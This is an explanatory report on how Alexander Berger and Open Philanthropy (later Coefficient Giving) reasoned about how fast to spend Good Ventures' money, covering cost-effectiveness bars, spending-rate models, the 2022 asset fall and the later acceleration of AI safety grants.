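# Alexander Berger on how fast Open Philanthropy should spend Good Ventures' money

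## Whose money it is and why its pace is a question

Alexander Berger is the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which studies causes and advises wealthy donors on grants. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it advises on belongs to Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and has given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna. The couple mean to give away virtually all of the rest within their lifetimes. Since 2021 Berger has argued in public about how much of the money to give away each year and how much to keep invested for later.

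The aim of spending everything down is older than Berger's arguments about pace. The Washington Post's 2014 profile *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* reported that the couple believed most of Moskovitz's fortune, which Forbes then put at $8.1 billion, should return to society in their lifetimes. In their founders' letter in *Our Story*, Tuna and Moskovitz promise to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door." Both were in their mid-twenties in 2010, so the deadline is decades away, and they have far more to decide about timing than an eighty-year-old donor with the same aim would.

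### Who recommends and who decides

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, run in partnership with Good Ventures. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Berger was one of GiveWell's first hires and was analysing the cost-effectiveness of charities by 2011, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the podcast interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Berger came to research global public health and was a little sceptical of the interest in AI risk.

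In 2021 Open Philanthropy made Berger co-chief executive alongside Holden Karnofsky, another co-founder. Berger ran global health and wellbeing, the half of the portfolio that covers health, poverty, economic growth and farm animals. Karnofsky ran the longtermist half, which focused on the very long-run future. The organisation later renamed that half global catastrophic risks, meaning chiefly risks from AI and pandemics. *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2023) announced in July 2023 that Berger would lead the whole organisation. Berger's earlier writing on the pace of spending therefore mostly concerns global health and wellbeing.

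In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) reminded readers that Open Philanthropy recommends grants and does not ultimately control what Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do with their wealth. In the earliest days, staff got a grant approved by emailing Tuna. The couple's day-to-day involvement rose and fell over the years, and staff came to make some decisions on their own. From about 2023 Tuna in particular became more involved again, and Berger warned that some choices staff had recently made alone would now reflect the couple's input. He also described the couple's deference to staff as appropriate and welcome. A spending rate in one of his posts is therefore advice that the funders usually take, and a change of pace after 2023 may owe as much to them as to his reasoning. Tuna has said she wants to spend faster.

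Other donors now matter too. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented its new name as a commitment to helping more funders. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that over $200 million of the year's giving came from people other than herself and Moskovitz.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to spend

A donor who waits has more to give, because invested money earns a return, and may also know better how to give it. *The best reason to give later*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents learning as the main reason to wait. A small fraction of today's charitable activity seems to produce much of the knowledge about what works, so the post recommends putting most other donations either into activities better designed to produce such knowledge or into savings.

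The economist Philip Trammell makes the most ambitious case for waiting. Speaking to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' …*, he pointed out how much a fund could grow over a long future. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two. Whoever eventually spends the money will also know things that no one knows today, much as a donor two hundred years ago could not have known that bed nets prevent malaria. It would be a coincidence if money could do the most good now, and a patient fund can wait for a better time. Less patient people will spend on the near term anyway. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, treats this as a strategic problem, in which a patient donor has to consider how his spending schedule changes everyone else's. The obvious dangers of waiting are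 that war or financial collapse destroys the fund, that its trustees drift from the founder's purpose, or that humanity dies out before the money is spent.

A lifetime limit removes most of the investment growth on which this case rests. If a couple spread their giving evenly over fifty years, the average dollar waits twenty-five years and, at 5% a year, grows to about $3.40. That gain disappears if the cost of doing a given amount of good also rises by 5% a year. Trammell said the neglected option was to wait longer than a human lifetime, which Tuna and Moskovitz have ruled out. The limit does protect them from trustees in the distant future, and they keep the benefit of learning and the chance that a better time to give will come within a few decades.

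A smaller financial argument for patience applies over any period. Another forum post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, bases it on the "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP), the discount that people apply to their own welfare merely because it comes later. If investors are content with a 7% return, and 2 points of it compensate them for impatience, then they expect the cost of a unit of welfare to rise by only 5% a year. A donor who cares equally about people now and next year can invest at 7% and do 2% more good by waiting a year. Over twenty-five years that would come to about 64% more. The argument is weakest in assuming that the cost of helping the people a donor cares about rises at the same rate as the cost of investors' own welfare. If the cheapest ways of saving lives in poor countries are running out quickly, the cost of saving a life there may rise by much more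 than 5% a year.

Berger and his colleague Peter Favaloro made roughly that reply in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* (2021), where they wrote that saving is not "free". The world is getting richer and healthier, so the remaining opportunities to improve it are getting worse. The deadline also means that money held back now has to be spent later, on top of what those years would have received anyway. A donor who funds the best opportunities first gets less from each further dollar in the same year, so the added money goes to weaker grants. Given both effects, the best rate in their model was about 9% of assets a year for the kind of giving GiveWell recommends.

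Other donors are also a reason to spend quickly. If new funders arrive later, they will fund many of the good opportunities an early donor was saving for. And Favaloro and Berger thought Open Philanthropy would find it much easier to raise money from others while it was visibly spending what it had.

Waiting to learn more can also allow harm to continue. Tuna has said that her advisers identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but then moved slowly, partly because they decided to wait for more data. Lead irreversibly damages children's brains, and she told Stanford PACS that she wished they had acted sooner.

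### The position Berger inherited

Karnofsky gave the organisation's first public answer in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), which set a yearly budget of 5% of the available capital. American law requires private foundations to pay out at least that much. The rule hardly affected the couple, who held most of their wealth outside a foundation, but 5% was a slow pace by the standards of large donors. It was also close to the real return they could expect, so giving 5% a year would keep the capital about the same size indefinitely. The budget made sense only as a temporary measure, and Karnofsky said the percentage would rise as the organisation's capacity grew.

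Within the budget, a grant had to look clearly better than giving the same sum in cash to some of the poorest people in the world, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Cash transfers were the comparison because Karnofsky believed that a donor could give away very large amounts this way at any point in the next couple of decades. Money kept for later could therefore do at least as much good as cash transfers, so a grant that could not do better was not worth making. He conceded that the standard might be too lax if much better uses for billions of dollars turned up.

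The recommendation for GiveWell's top charities was about $44.4 million. Karnofsky wanted Good Ventures either to fill the most valuable gaps completely, which would take $24.9 million, or to cover half of a wider set of good opportunities, whichever came to more. The second amount was larger. He left the other half open because a foundation that filled every gap would teach individual donors that their gifts made no difference, and in time they would stop giving.

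A year later Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, kept the 5% budget but changed the comparison. He now asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning a dollar the couple save today and give away only when the fortune is running out. It might go to something far better than cash, and he imagined four ways this could happen: a change of view about the moral weight of the far future, a change of view about animals, a large need for money in an outstanding cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness, and something nobody had thought of. He gave each an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities today. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Since 0.34 × 5 is 1.7, the last dollar would be expected to do more good than a dollar given to the top charities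 now, even if it achieves nothing in the other 66% of cases.

The calculation depends heavily on the four possibilities being independent. If they all succeeded or all failed together, the chance of success would be only 10%. Suppose the money otherwise went to cash transfers, which GiveWell then rated at between a third and a seventh as good as its top charities. The last dollar would then be worth at most 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × ⅓, or 0.8 of a dollar given today, and the conclusion would reverse. Karnofsky offered the figures as a very rough way of thinking and called his view tentative and unstable. In this argument, AI risk was a reason to save, because he had seen few places to give in the field so far and thought there might be billions of dollars' worth later.

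The new estimate alone implied giving the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, slightly more than the year before, and Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell arrived at the same level for similar reasons. Karnofsky did not want to change a budget by $100 million a year whenever his view of a hard question changed, because grantees and other donors have to plan. He was also uneasy about giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor in order to save for speculative projects. The estimate of the last dollar so had little influence on the amount, and Karnofsky admitted it was of very limited use in judging particular grants.

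### The bar and its units

Berger's later posts add a numerical bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which Open Philanthropy will recommend a grant now rather than keep the money for later or for another programme. Lowering the bar speeds up spending because more grants clear it.

Open Philanthropy bases its units on income. It assumes that the value of income to a person follows its logarithm, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the income of the person who gets it. A dollar counts as 1x for someone who earns $50,000 a year and 100x for someone who earns $500, which is roughly the value assigned to cash transfers to the very poor.

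To compare health gains with income gains, Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* values a year of healthy life at $100,000. That equals the value of raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year (if each earns $50,000, the raises total 200 × $500). A programme that saves a healthy year for $100 therefore produces $100,000 of value for $100, and scores 1,000x. If it saved a healthy year for $50, it would score 2,000x.

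The $100,000 value for a healthy year of life is a judgement. Most studies find that people would give up between six months and ten years of income for another healthy year, or $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income. In a 2019 survey that GiveWell commissioned in rural Kenya and Ghana, families valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Favaloro and Berger chose two years of income, partly to stay near GiveWell's figure of 1.6. The organisation had used $50,000 until 2021, so a health programme with the same results scores higher under the new value.

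The bar was 100x, the level of cash transfers, until 2019. Open Philanthropy then raised it to roughly 1,000x because GiveWell's top charities still had unfunded work at about that level. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* argues for holding every programme and every year to one standard, because if the last dollar does more good in one place than in another, moving money there does more good with the same budget. Comparisons between years have to allow for investment returns. At a 5% return, a dollar saved becomes $1.05 after a year, so a grant at 1,000x today is equivalent to one at about 950x next year.

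These units measure benefits to people alive now or soon. Open Philanthropy used judgement, not these units, to divide its money among human health, farm animals and the far future. Even for human health, Favaloro and Berger were not confident that either the bar or the estimates they compared with it were right to within a factor of two.

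## The 2021 spending model and the 2022 fall in assets

For the kind of giving GiveWell recommends, Open Philanthropy replaced Karnofsky's fixed 5% budget with a model for calculating how fast to spend. In *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Karnofsky (2020) described an early version, which staff built with GiveWell's help and used to set that year's $100 million allocation. Berger and Favaloro gave the model's main results in November 2021, shortly before a fall in the stock market cut the money available almost in half.

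### From a list of grants to a spending rate

*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro 2022) started from an ideal procedure. A funder who knew how much good every possible grant would do in each of the next fifty years, roughly the time that Tuna and Moskovitz have to give everything away, would rank all the grants by cost-effectiveness and set aside money for them in order, starting with the best, until the money ran out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant to get money would be the bar.

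The funder discounts the cost of later grants to account for investment returns. At 7% a year, it ranks a $2 million grant in 2032 about equal to a $1 million grant in 2022 that does the same amount of good.

Nobody can write such a list, so Open Philanthropy approximated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that runs the same calculation many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities. Karnofsky named four of them:

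- how quickly grants get worse as a funder spends more within one year
- how quickly good opportunities disappear as the world improves
- how fast other donors increase their giving
- the return on investments

Berger and Favaloro added the chance that research will turn up new opportunities.

The best spending rate came out at about 9% of assets a year in November 2021 and 8–10% in July 2022. This percentage applies only to money Open Philanthropy expects to spend eventually on programmes like those GiveWell recommends. Staff would set the cost-effectiveness bar so that the coming year's grants above it add up to that share.

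Spending 9% of assets a year puts much of the giving early. A fund that earned 5% a year and paid out the same number of dollars every year for fifty years would pay out only about 5.5% of its assets in the first year. If it paid out 9% every year instead, it would shrink, and so would its yearly giving. Favaloro and Berger noticed that the spending their model recommended fell each year in dollar terms, and suspected that this was a flaw in the model rather than a real finding.

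The bar also falls, by roughly 4% a year, which mostly offsets investment returns. If it kept falling at that rate, a bar of 1,000x would drop to about 660x after ten years and 130x after fifty. The fifty-year figure is close to the value of cash transfers, which Karnofsky had used as his comparison in 2015.

The model doesn't cover farm animals, AI or other catastrophic risks. So 9% was never a recommended rate for all of Good Ventures' money, and a donor worried about AI can't use it to decide whether to give sooner.

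### The returns curve

A returns curve describes how marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the last dollar, falls as spending rises. For GiveWell's recommendations, Favaloro and Berger assumed that it falls in proportion to

funding^−0.375.

Doubling the funding multiplies marginal cost-effectiveness by 2^−0.375, or 0.77, which is a cut of 23%.

They used this figure to set the bar. Because they had decided to value health more highly, the old bar was equivalent to about 1,300x in the new units. But they also thought that expected future funding for GiveWell's recommendations had roughly doubled since 2019, which lowered the bar to 0.77 × 1,300, or about 1,000x. The stated bar therefore stayed at 1,000x, but the real standard for GiveWell's programmes fell by about 20%.

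The exponent comes from curves that Favaloro and Berger fitted to GiveWell's projections. In 2020 GiveWell had found about $210 million of grants at least ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The curve implies about $380 million at eight times cash, close to the roughly $400 million GiveWell expected to find at that level in 2021. The match is encouraging, but GiveWell was very uncertain about the projections and would not have wanted to defend them independently.

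Returns diminish faster in research and advocacy. Favaloro and Berger started by assuming that returns in these areas were closer to logarithmic. With logarithmic returns, doubling the money halves the good done by the last dollar.

The curve also helps explain why Favaloro and Berger held that saving has a downside. Suppose a donor has $100 million for each of two years with equally good opportunities. If she saves the first year's money at 5% interest, she has $205 million for the second. With this exponent, the good done in a year is proportional to that year's funding to the power of 0.625, so $205 million does only about 1.57 times as much good as $100 million. Spending $100 million in each year would do twice as much good as spending $100 million in one, so saving loses her about 22% of the good despite the interest.

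This example overstates the loss for a donor with decades left, who can spread the saved money over many later years. It also assumes that each year's opportunities don't depend on what was funded the year before. A child who dies of malaria this year cannot be saved next year, but a district without bednets may still need them. The loss grows as the deadline approaches, because fewer years remain in which to spend the savings. It adds to any loss from opportunities getting worse as poor countries become healthier.

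Favaloro and Berger did not work out whether setting the bar too high would do more harm than setting it too low. Visible spending might attract other donors, which is a reason to set the bar low, and if a lot of new money arrived, the right bar would be lower still. They considered it unclear in theory which error was worse and used their best guess.

### Plans made before the fall

A week after the technical post, Berger (2021) announced in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021, three times the previous year's amount. He tentatively planned $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023. He gave four reasons: GiveWell had found more good grants, Open Philanthropy expected more money from its own funders and from others, it now valued health more highly, and the new modelling pointed to a lower bar for funding.

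Berger preferred announcing an amount to simply funding everything above the bar, partly because GiveWell needs to know years ahead how much research to do and how many staff to hire. He also thought good news about GiveWell would often be good news about other programmes. If GiveWell found $5 billion a year of grants above the bar where he had expected $500 million, he would expect the rest of global health and wellbeing to find more as well. The right response would be to raise the bar, because funding all of GiveWell's new grants would leave little for anything else.

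Berger would not change the planned $500 million in response to modest shifts in other donors' giving to GiveWell, but he might revise it if available assets, the bar or other opportunities changed substantially.

Karnofsky and Berger then set targets for the whole organisation in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. They reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021. They aimed to double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025, which implied more than $800 million in 2022 and more than $1.2 billion a year by 2025.

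### What the fall did to the bar

A stock market decline reduced available assets by about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022. Tuna and Moskovitz still intended to give away virtually everything. A funder working down a ranked list of grants stops sooner with less money, so the bar for funding rises.

The exponent gives a rough estimate of how much the bar would rise. As an illustration, if all funding for GiveWell's recommendations, including money from other donors, fell by 40%, the last dollar would do 0.6^−0.375, or about 1.21, times as much good as before. A bar of 1,000x would then rise to about 1,210x.

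Berger and Favaloro put the new bar for global health and wellbeing at roughly 1,100x to 1,200x. This is slightly lower than the bar in the illustration, even though they also accounted for GiveWell finding more grants than expected, which raises the bar. They had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of grants at eight times cash or better in 2022, but it was on track to find at least $600 million. One likely explanation for the lower figure is that other donors' money had not fallen as far. If other donors supplied half the funding and gave as much as before, a 40% cut by Open Philanthropy would reduce the total by only 20% and raise the bar to about 1,090x.

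Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2022, $50 million more than in 2021 but 30% less than planned. New giving opportunities GiveWell had found partly offset the effect of the fall in assets.

Total giving grew too. In July, Berger and Favaloro expected to spend more in global health and wellbeing than in any earlier year, both in dollars and as a share of assets. Spending could rise even though a smaller fortune had lowered the target, because they had been spending well below it. In 2021 they had thought that spending 9% of assets would be much faster than any pace they had reached.

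Over all of 2022, the assets lost almost half their value. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reported over $650 million of grants for the year, a record but well short of double the 2021 total. He expected over $700 million in 2023 and dropped the goals for 2024 and 2025, ending the promise to triple giving after about a year.

### Why GiveWell's share moved most

Berger and Favaloro used two imaginary charities to explain why a fall in assets should affect GiveWell's recommendations more than other programmes. A bednet charity might spend its first $10 million at 1,100x and its next $10 million at 1,000x, because the additional nets would go to a district with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might spend its first $10 million at 2,000x and its next $10 million at 500x, because it soon runs out of specialists to hire.

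At a bar of 1,000x, the bednet charity gets $20 million and the research charity gets $10 million. If the bar rises to 1,150x, the bednet charity gets nothing and the research charity still gets $10 million. Many of GiveWell's grants sit close to the bar, so a small change in the bar determines whether they receive money.

The same thing happens with smooth curves. Suppose a funder divides its budget equally between GiveWell's recommendations, with an exponent of 0.375, and research with logarithmic returns. If its budget fell by 40%, the funder would have to cut funding for GiveWell's recommendations by about 54% and for research by about 26% to keep a common bar.

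Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen added in October 2023 that GiveWell's allocation was also one of the easier places to save money quickly, because Open Philanthropy had already promised program officers about 75% of the rest of its projected 2024 spending on global health and wellbeing.

The change affected GiveWell immediately. Early in 2022, it had more money than it could spend on grants above its cost-effectiveness bar. By July, GiveWell (2022) expected to raise $500–600 million and to find up to $750 million of grants at least six times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It planned to raise its bar from six times cash to ten. In November, GiveWell's *Our recommendations for giving in 2022* (2022) put highly cost-effective funding needs at $900 million and the fundraising goal at $600 million.

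### The cost of choosing the wrong amount

The model was consistent with giving anything from about $250 million to $450 million, not just $350 million, depending on what GiveWell found and how much other donors gave. Berger and Favaloro estimated that giving $100 million too much or too little would do only as much damage as wasting $5 million.

The loss is small because money moved away from its best use still does almost as much good. At the optimum, the last dollar does the same good wherever it is spent, so moving one dollar loses nothing. As more money is misplaced, each further dollar does less good than it could have elsewhere. The total loss is roughly half the amount misplaced times this gap for the last dollar. A loss of $5 million on $100 million therefore implies a final gap of about 10%. The curve gives a similar answer, since raising funding from $350 million to $450 million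 lowers marginal cost-effectiveness by about 9%, for a loss of about $4.5 million.

The model left such a wide range that Open Philanthropy chose the amount for other reasons. In 2020 Karnofsky chose a figure at the top of the range because Tuna and Moskovitz preferred to spend faster. In 2022 Berger and Favaloro committed to the middle of their range before they knew how much GiveWell would raise from others, because they didn't want to discourage other donors. Karnofsky had had the same concern in 2015.

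The penalty is small only for small errors. By the same approximation, an error of $200 million costs about $20 million, four times as much. The estimate also depends on the model's optimum being correct. If opportunities to save lives are disappearing much faster than the model assumes, the whole range could be too low.

### An announcement that held other donors back

In a footnote to the July 2022 post, Berger wrote, "I feel some responsibility for the gap" in GiveWell's funding. He had announced the tentative $500 million in 2021, around the time GiveWell disclosed that it expected to carry about $110 million into 2022. Some donors concluded that GiveWell had enough money and held off. Berger still thought it right to share the projections with GiveWell so that it could plan, but he regretted not doing more to stress, in private and in public, that the plan was tentative and that GiveWell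 could easily end up short.

The size of the effect is uncertain. GiveWell later wrote that it might have raised more without its message about carrying money over, but that it had found little sign of lasting damage in 2022. It also carried over much less than it had announced, because it had miscalculated its income and spending.

Berger urged other donors to look at GiveWell that year, estimating that its marginal recommendations would do about 20% more good than in 2021. He and his wife had put money aside a few years earlier for an exceptional opportunity, and now planned to recommend that half of it go to GiveWell's recommendations, on top of their usual giving.

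### Why the bar doubled in 2023

In October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen committed $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations, or $100 million a year. This was the same as in 2020 and a fifth of what Berger had planned for each of 2022 and 2023. They had raised the bar for global health and wellbeing to slightly over 2,000x.

The fall in assets explains only part of this. By then assets had recovered to about a third below their level at the end of 2021. On GiveWell's returns curve, cutting funding by a third raises a bar of 1,000x to about 1,160x, and even under logarithmic returns it would reach only 1,500x. Funding would have to fall by 84% for the bar to double on GiveWell's curve. The bar also rose most after July 2022, while assets were recovering somewhat.

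Berger and Oehlsen gave two further reasons for the slowdown in giving to GiveWell. They now expected to give less to global health and wellbeing than they had planned, partly because of a shift towards catastrophic risks. Newer programmes, such as South Asian air quality and global health research, had also found more grants with high returns, which left less of the same budget for grants with lower returns. The slowdown was therefore due in good part to competition from other causes, and not only to a decision to save more for later years.

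Growth in giving by GiveWell's other donors strengthened the case for a cut. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection for their 2024 giving was $421 million, up from about $117 million five years earlier. These donors would pay for many of GiveWell's best grants even without Open Philanthropy, whose money would then go to weaker grants near the funding bar. In farm animal welfare, by contrast, some of the best grants would often go unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

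Berger and Oehlsen expected GiveWell's marginal grants to fall short of the new bar by perhaps 0–30%. Applying the bar strictly might have ruled out the whole $300 million. They gave it because they did not think their estimates were that precise, felt an obligation to GiveWell and its grantees after a long partnership, and wanted GiveWell to have a few years of predictable support. They warned that this could be their last large commitment if the gap proved real and lasting.

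### A model that outsiders cannot check

Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the model. In December 2020 Karnofsky hoped to share the full details once staff had written them up and checked them. In November 2021 Favaloro and Berger still hoped to share the analysis and code, and in July 2022 they hoped to publish the exercise within a year. A reader of the 2023 announcement asked why the bar was slightly over 2,000x and not 1,800x or 2,200x, and whether there was an analysis to share, but got no answer in the discussion. Berger later put the bar at about 2,100x and referred another reader to the earlier posts for the reasoning. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving still cited its modelling as a reason to spread funding evenly over time, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

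Favaloro and Berger published the exponent of their returns curve, so outsiders can reproduce its arithmetic. But the best spending rate of 9% also depends on unpublished assumptions about investment returns, other donors and how quickly the world is improving. Without them, outsiders cannot reproduce the 9% or tell whether a modest change in one assumption would move it to 6% or to 15%.

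## Why spending on AI risk sped up

At the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy began an internal review of how Good Ventures should divide its money between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks. Berger reported in his March 2024 letter that Open Philanthropy had concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks, as long as staff could find good enough grants. His reasons were the fall in assets, the collapse of another large funder, and progress in AI. He still expected AI's effects to unfold "over the next few decades," and the argument that a deadline might be close came later.

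### The case for moving money in 2023

Berger thought a smaller fortune should affect spending on catastrophic risks less than spending on health, where many grants are close to the funding bar. Grants on AI and pandemics vary much more in expected value, with some far above the bar and others far below it.

The lost funder was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy had expected it to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, a forecast Berger called very wrong in hindsight. When Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in late 2022, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for the field fell by more than half.

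Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns when it has no clear data, so halving a field's expected funding doubles the value of the next dollar. On the returns curve for GiveWell's recommendations, the same loss would raise that value by only about 30%. The argument that FTX's collapse justified faster spending is strong only if returns to spending on catastrophic risks diminish as fast as Open Philanthropy assumes. The argument also implies that Open Philanthropy had been undervaluing its grants in the field before the collapse, because it was counting on FTX money that never came.

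Breakthroughs in AI drew plenty of public attention to the risks, but little money from other philanthropists. Governments were passing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, so policy work looked more promising. Berger came to expect more transformative outcomes and gave more weight to avoiding bad ones. Some of his colleagues had already expected such breakthroughs and changed their views less.

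### A pause and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks in November 2022. It lifted the pause around the turn of the year, as Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. Karnofsky merged the lists and sorted the grants into tiers. He then estimated how much the organisation could spend each year to use up the money available for this work in 20 to 50 years, and looked for a tier that fitted that budget.

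About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have passed the new bar outright. Another 30% would have passed under conditions, for instance if the grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified. This is in some tension with Berger's claim that changing the bar makes little difference to these grants. Either the bar had risen a great deal or the grants were less spread out than he thought.

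Karnofsky also used a cruder method than the one for health. Attempts to estimate the value of every present and future grant had not produced recommendations he trusted, so he worked backwards from a reasonable budget. At the new bar, spending could roughly double before it was on track to use up the capital within about 20 years.

In his letter, Berger kept the higher bar and aimed to double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. He could do both only if the number of good opportunities grew. Open Philanthropy estimated that the set of grants above its bar had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in less than two years, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, the organisation would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and Berger had not decided which.

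In 2023 the expansion was "more about staffing than funding." Grants on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff had only doubled. Berger concluded that he had hired too slowly and that the team couldn't take advantage of the opportunities that interest in AI had created.

### The slow start in technical safety

A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that Open Philanthropy had moved too slowly on technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they don't. "We're now playing catchup," he wrote. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to this work in 2024.

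He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Meanwhile, better models had made the research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems, but Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice. After failing to find an experienced outside hire, Open Philanthropy gave the portfolio in late 2024 to Peter Favaloro, Berger's co-author on the 2021 spending model. No one was clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft.

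Open Philanthropy had the money but lacked the people to spend it well, and it judged the research by out-of-date results. These problems were different from setting the bar too high, and a better model of the ideal spending rate would not have fixed them.

The letter left open whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" as timelines seemed to shorten. Berger said the answer depended heavily on whether staff could find enough cost-effective grants to spend the money quickly.

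### Limits on Good Ventures and the search for other funders

Some good grants were also unavailable because Good Ventures decided in June 2024 to leave or stay out of several areas, some of them within AI. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Berger said that the foundation had made this decision itself and had not deferred to Open Philanthropy's weighing of the pros and cons. He expected the limits to constrain him and his staff somewhat more than before.

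Good Ventures eased the limits in October 2025. It became willing to fund work on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally) and to consider more right-of-center AI policy groups case by case. Berger did not consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was already directing other donors' money to work that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

The same month, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appealed for more such donors. An Open Philanthropy (2025) newsletter credits the post to Berger and Liz Givens, the director of partnerships. They wrote that they could typically point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

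Berger and Givens gave several reasons for the gap. Some strong grants fall outside Good Ventures' scope. Policy groups also need donors who suit their politics and country, so a conservative group gains more from a conservative donor's dollar. Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another. Independent donors may also notice what Open Philanthropy misses. Berger and Givens pointed to a separate fund that had been supporting technical safety while their own organisation was slow to do so.

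They also argued that the whole field was short of money. Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023. They estimated that philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 was roughly a twentieth of that, which puts it at around $450–750 million.

Berger and Givens were seeking donors, and they did not publish the calculation behind the 2–5 times figure. The figure also can't hold for unlimited sums, because outside donors would fund the best of these grants first. If it is even roughly right, part of the shortage was a lack of particular kinds of donor, which Good Ventures could not fix by spending its own money faster.

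### Berger's change of mind about timelines

In his March 2026 letter, Berger recalled that he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In each of the last few years, he had told himself that rapid progress did not have to slow down, while "on some level expecting that it probably would." He now found that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had, and he increasingly saw continued fast progress as the default.

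In a footnote he warned that this kind of reasoning can drive bubbles, because people see a trend continue, expect it to go on, and bet more on it. A good record over a few years shows that Berger's implicit forecast of a slowdown was poor, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will transform the world. That also depends on how quickly people put AI to use and on problems that current tests may not measure. Coefficient Giving therefore kept a mixed portfolio of work useful in many possible futures, and assigned one team, under Claire Zabel, to prepare for short timelines.

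By then the catch-up in technical safety was well under way. Berger reported that funding had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Early in 2025 his staff had concluded that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and mainly needed funding and talent. They published a detailed call for proposals and simplified the approval process.

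But he warned that total giving on AI might not "increase dramatically in 2026." Grantmakers could spend their time enlarging grants to existing organisations or helping to start new ones. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first, but may be able to use much more money in 2027 and 2028. If he had to choose, he preferred longer-term growth.

### Over $1 billion in a year

Giving did increase sharply. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, had taken over its AI work in March 2025. In September 2026 she gave new totals in the post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Commitments for technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. August alone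 accounted for $352 million.

Her figures cover more kinds of work than Berger's $46 million and $157 million, so the two series can't be combined into one trend. Her figures also count commitments, some of which last for years, so the money will reach the field more slowly than the yearly totals suggest. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years.

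Much of the increase came from larger grants. In 2026 the organisation made most of the catastrophic risk grants above $20 million in its history. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, exceeds Berger's total for technical safety in 2025. Staff also worked faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

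Oehlsen said the spending was urgent mainly because she had come to expect transformative AI sooner. She based this on model capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of AI. She was uncertain about the timing and thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI is further off. She also expected money from other donors and wanted the field to be ready for it.

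In his September 2026 interview with Smith, Berger based his explanation more on the purpose of philanthropy. He argued that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves, so donors can pay for expertise before regulators are ready, and regulators can later hire the people who have it.

### What a deadline does to the spending rate

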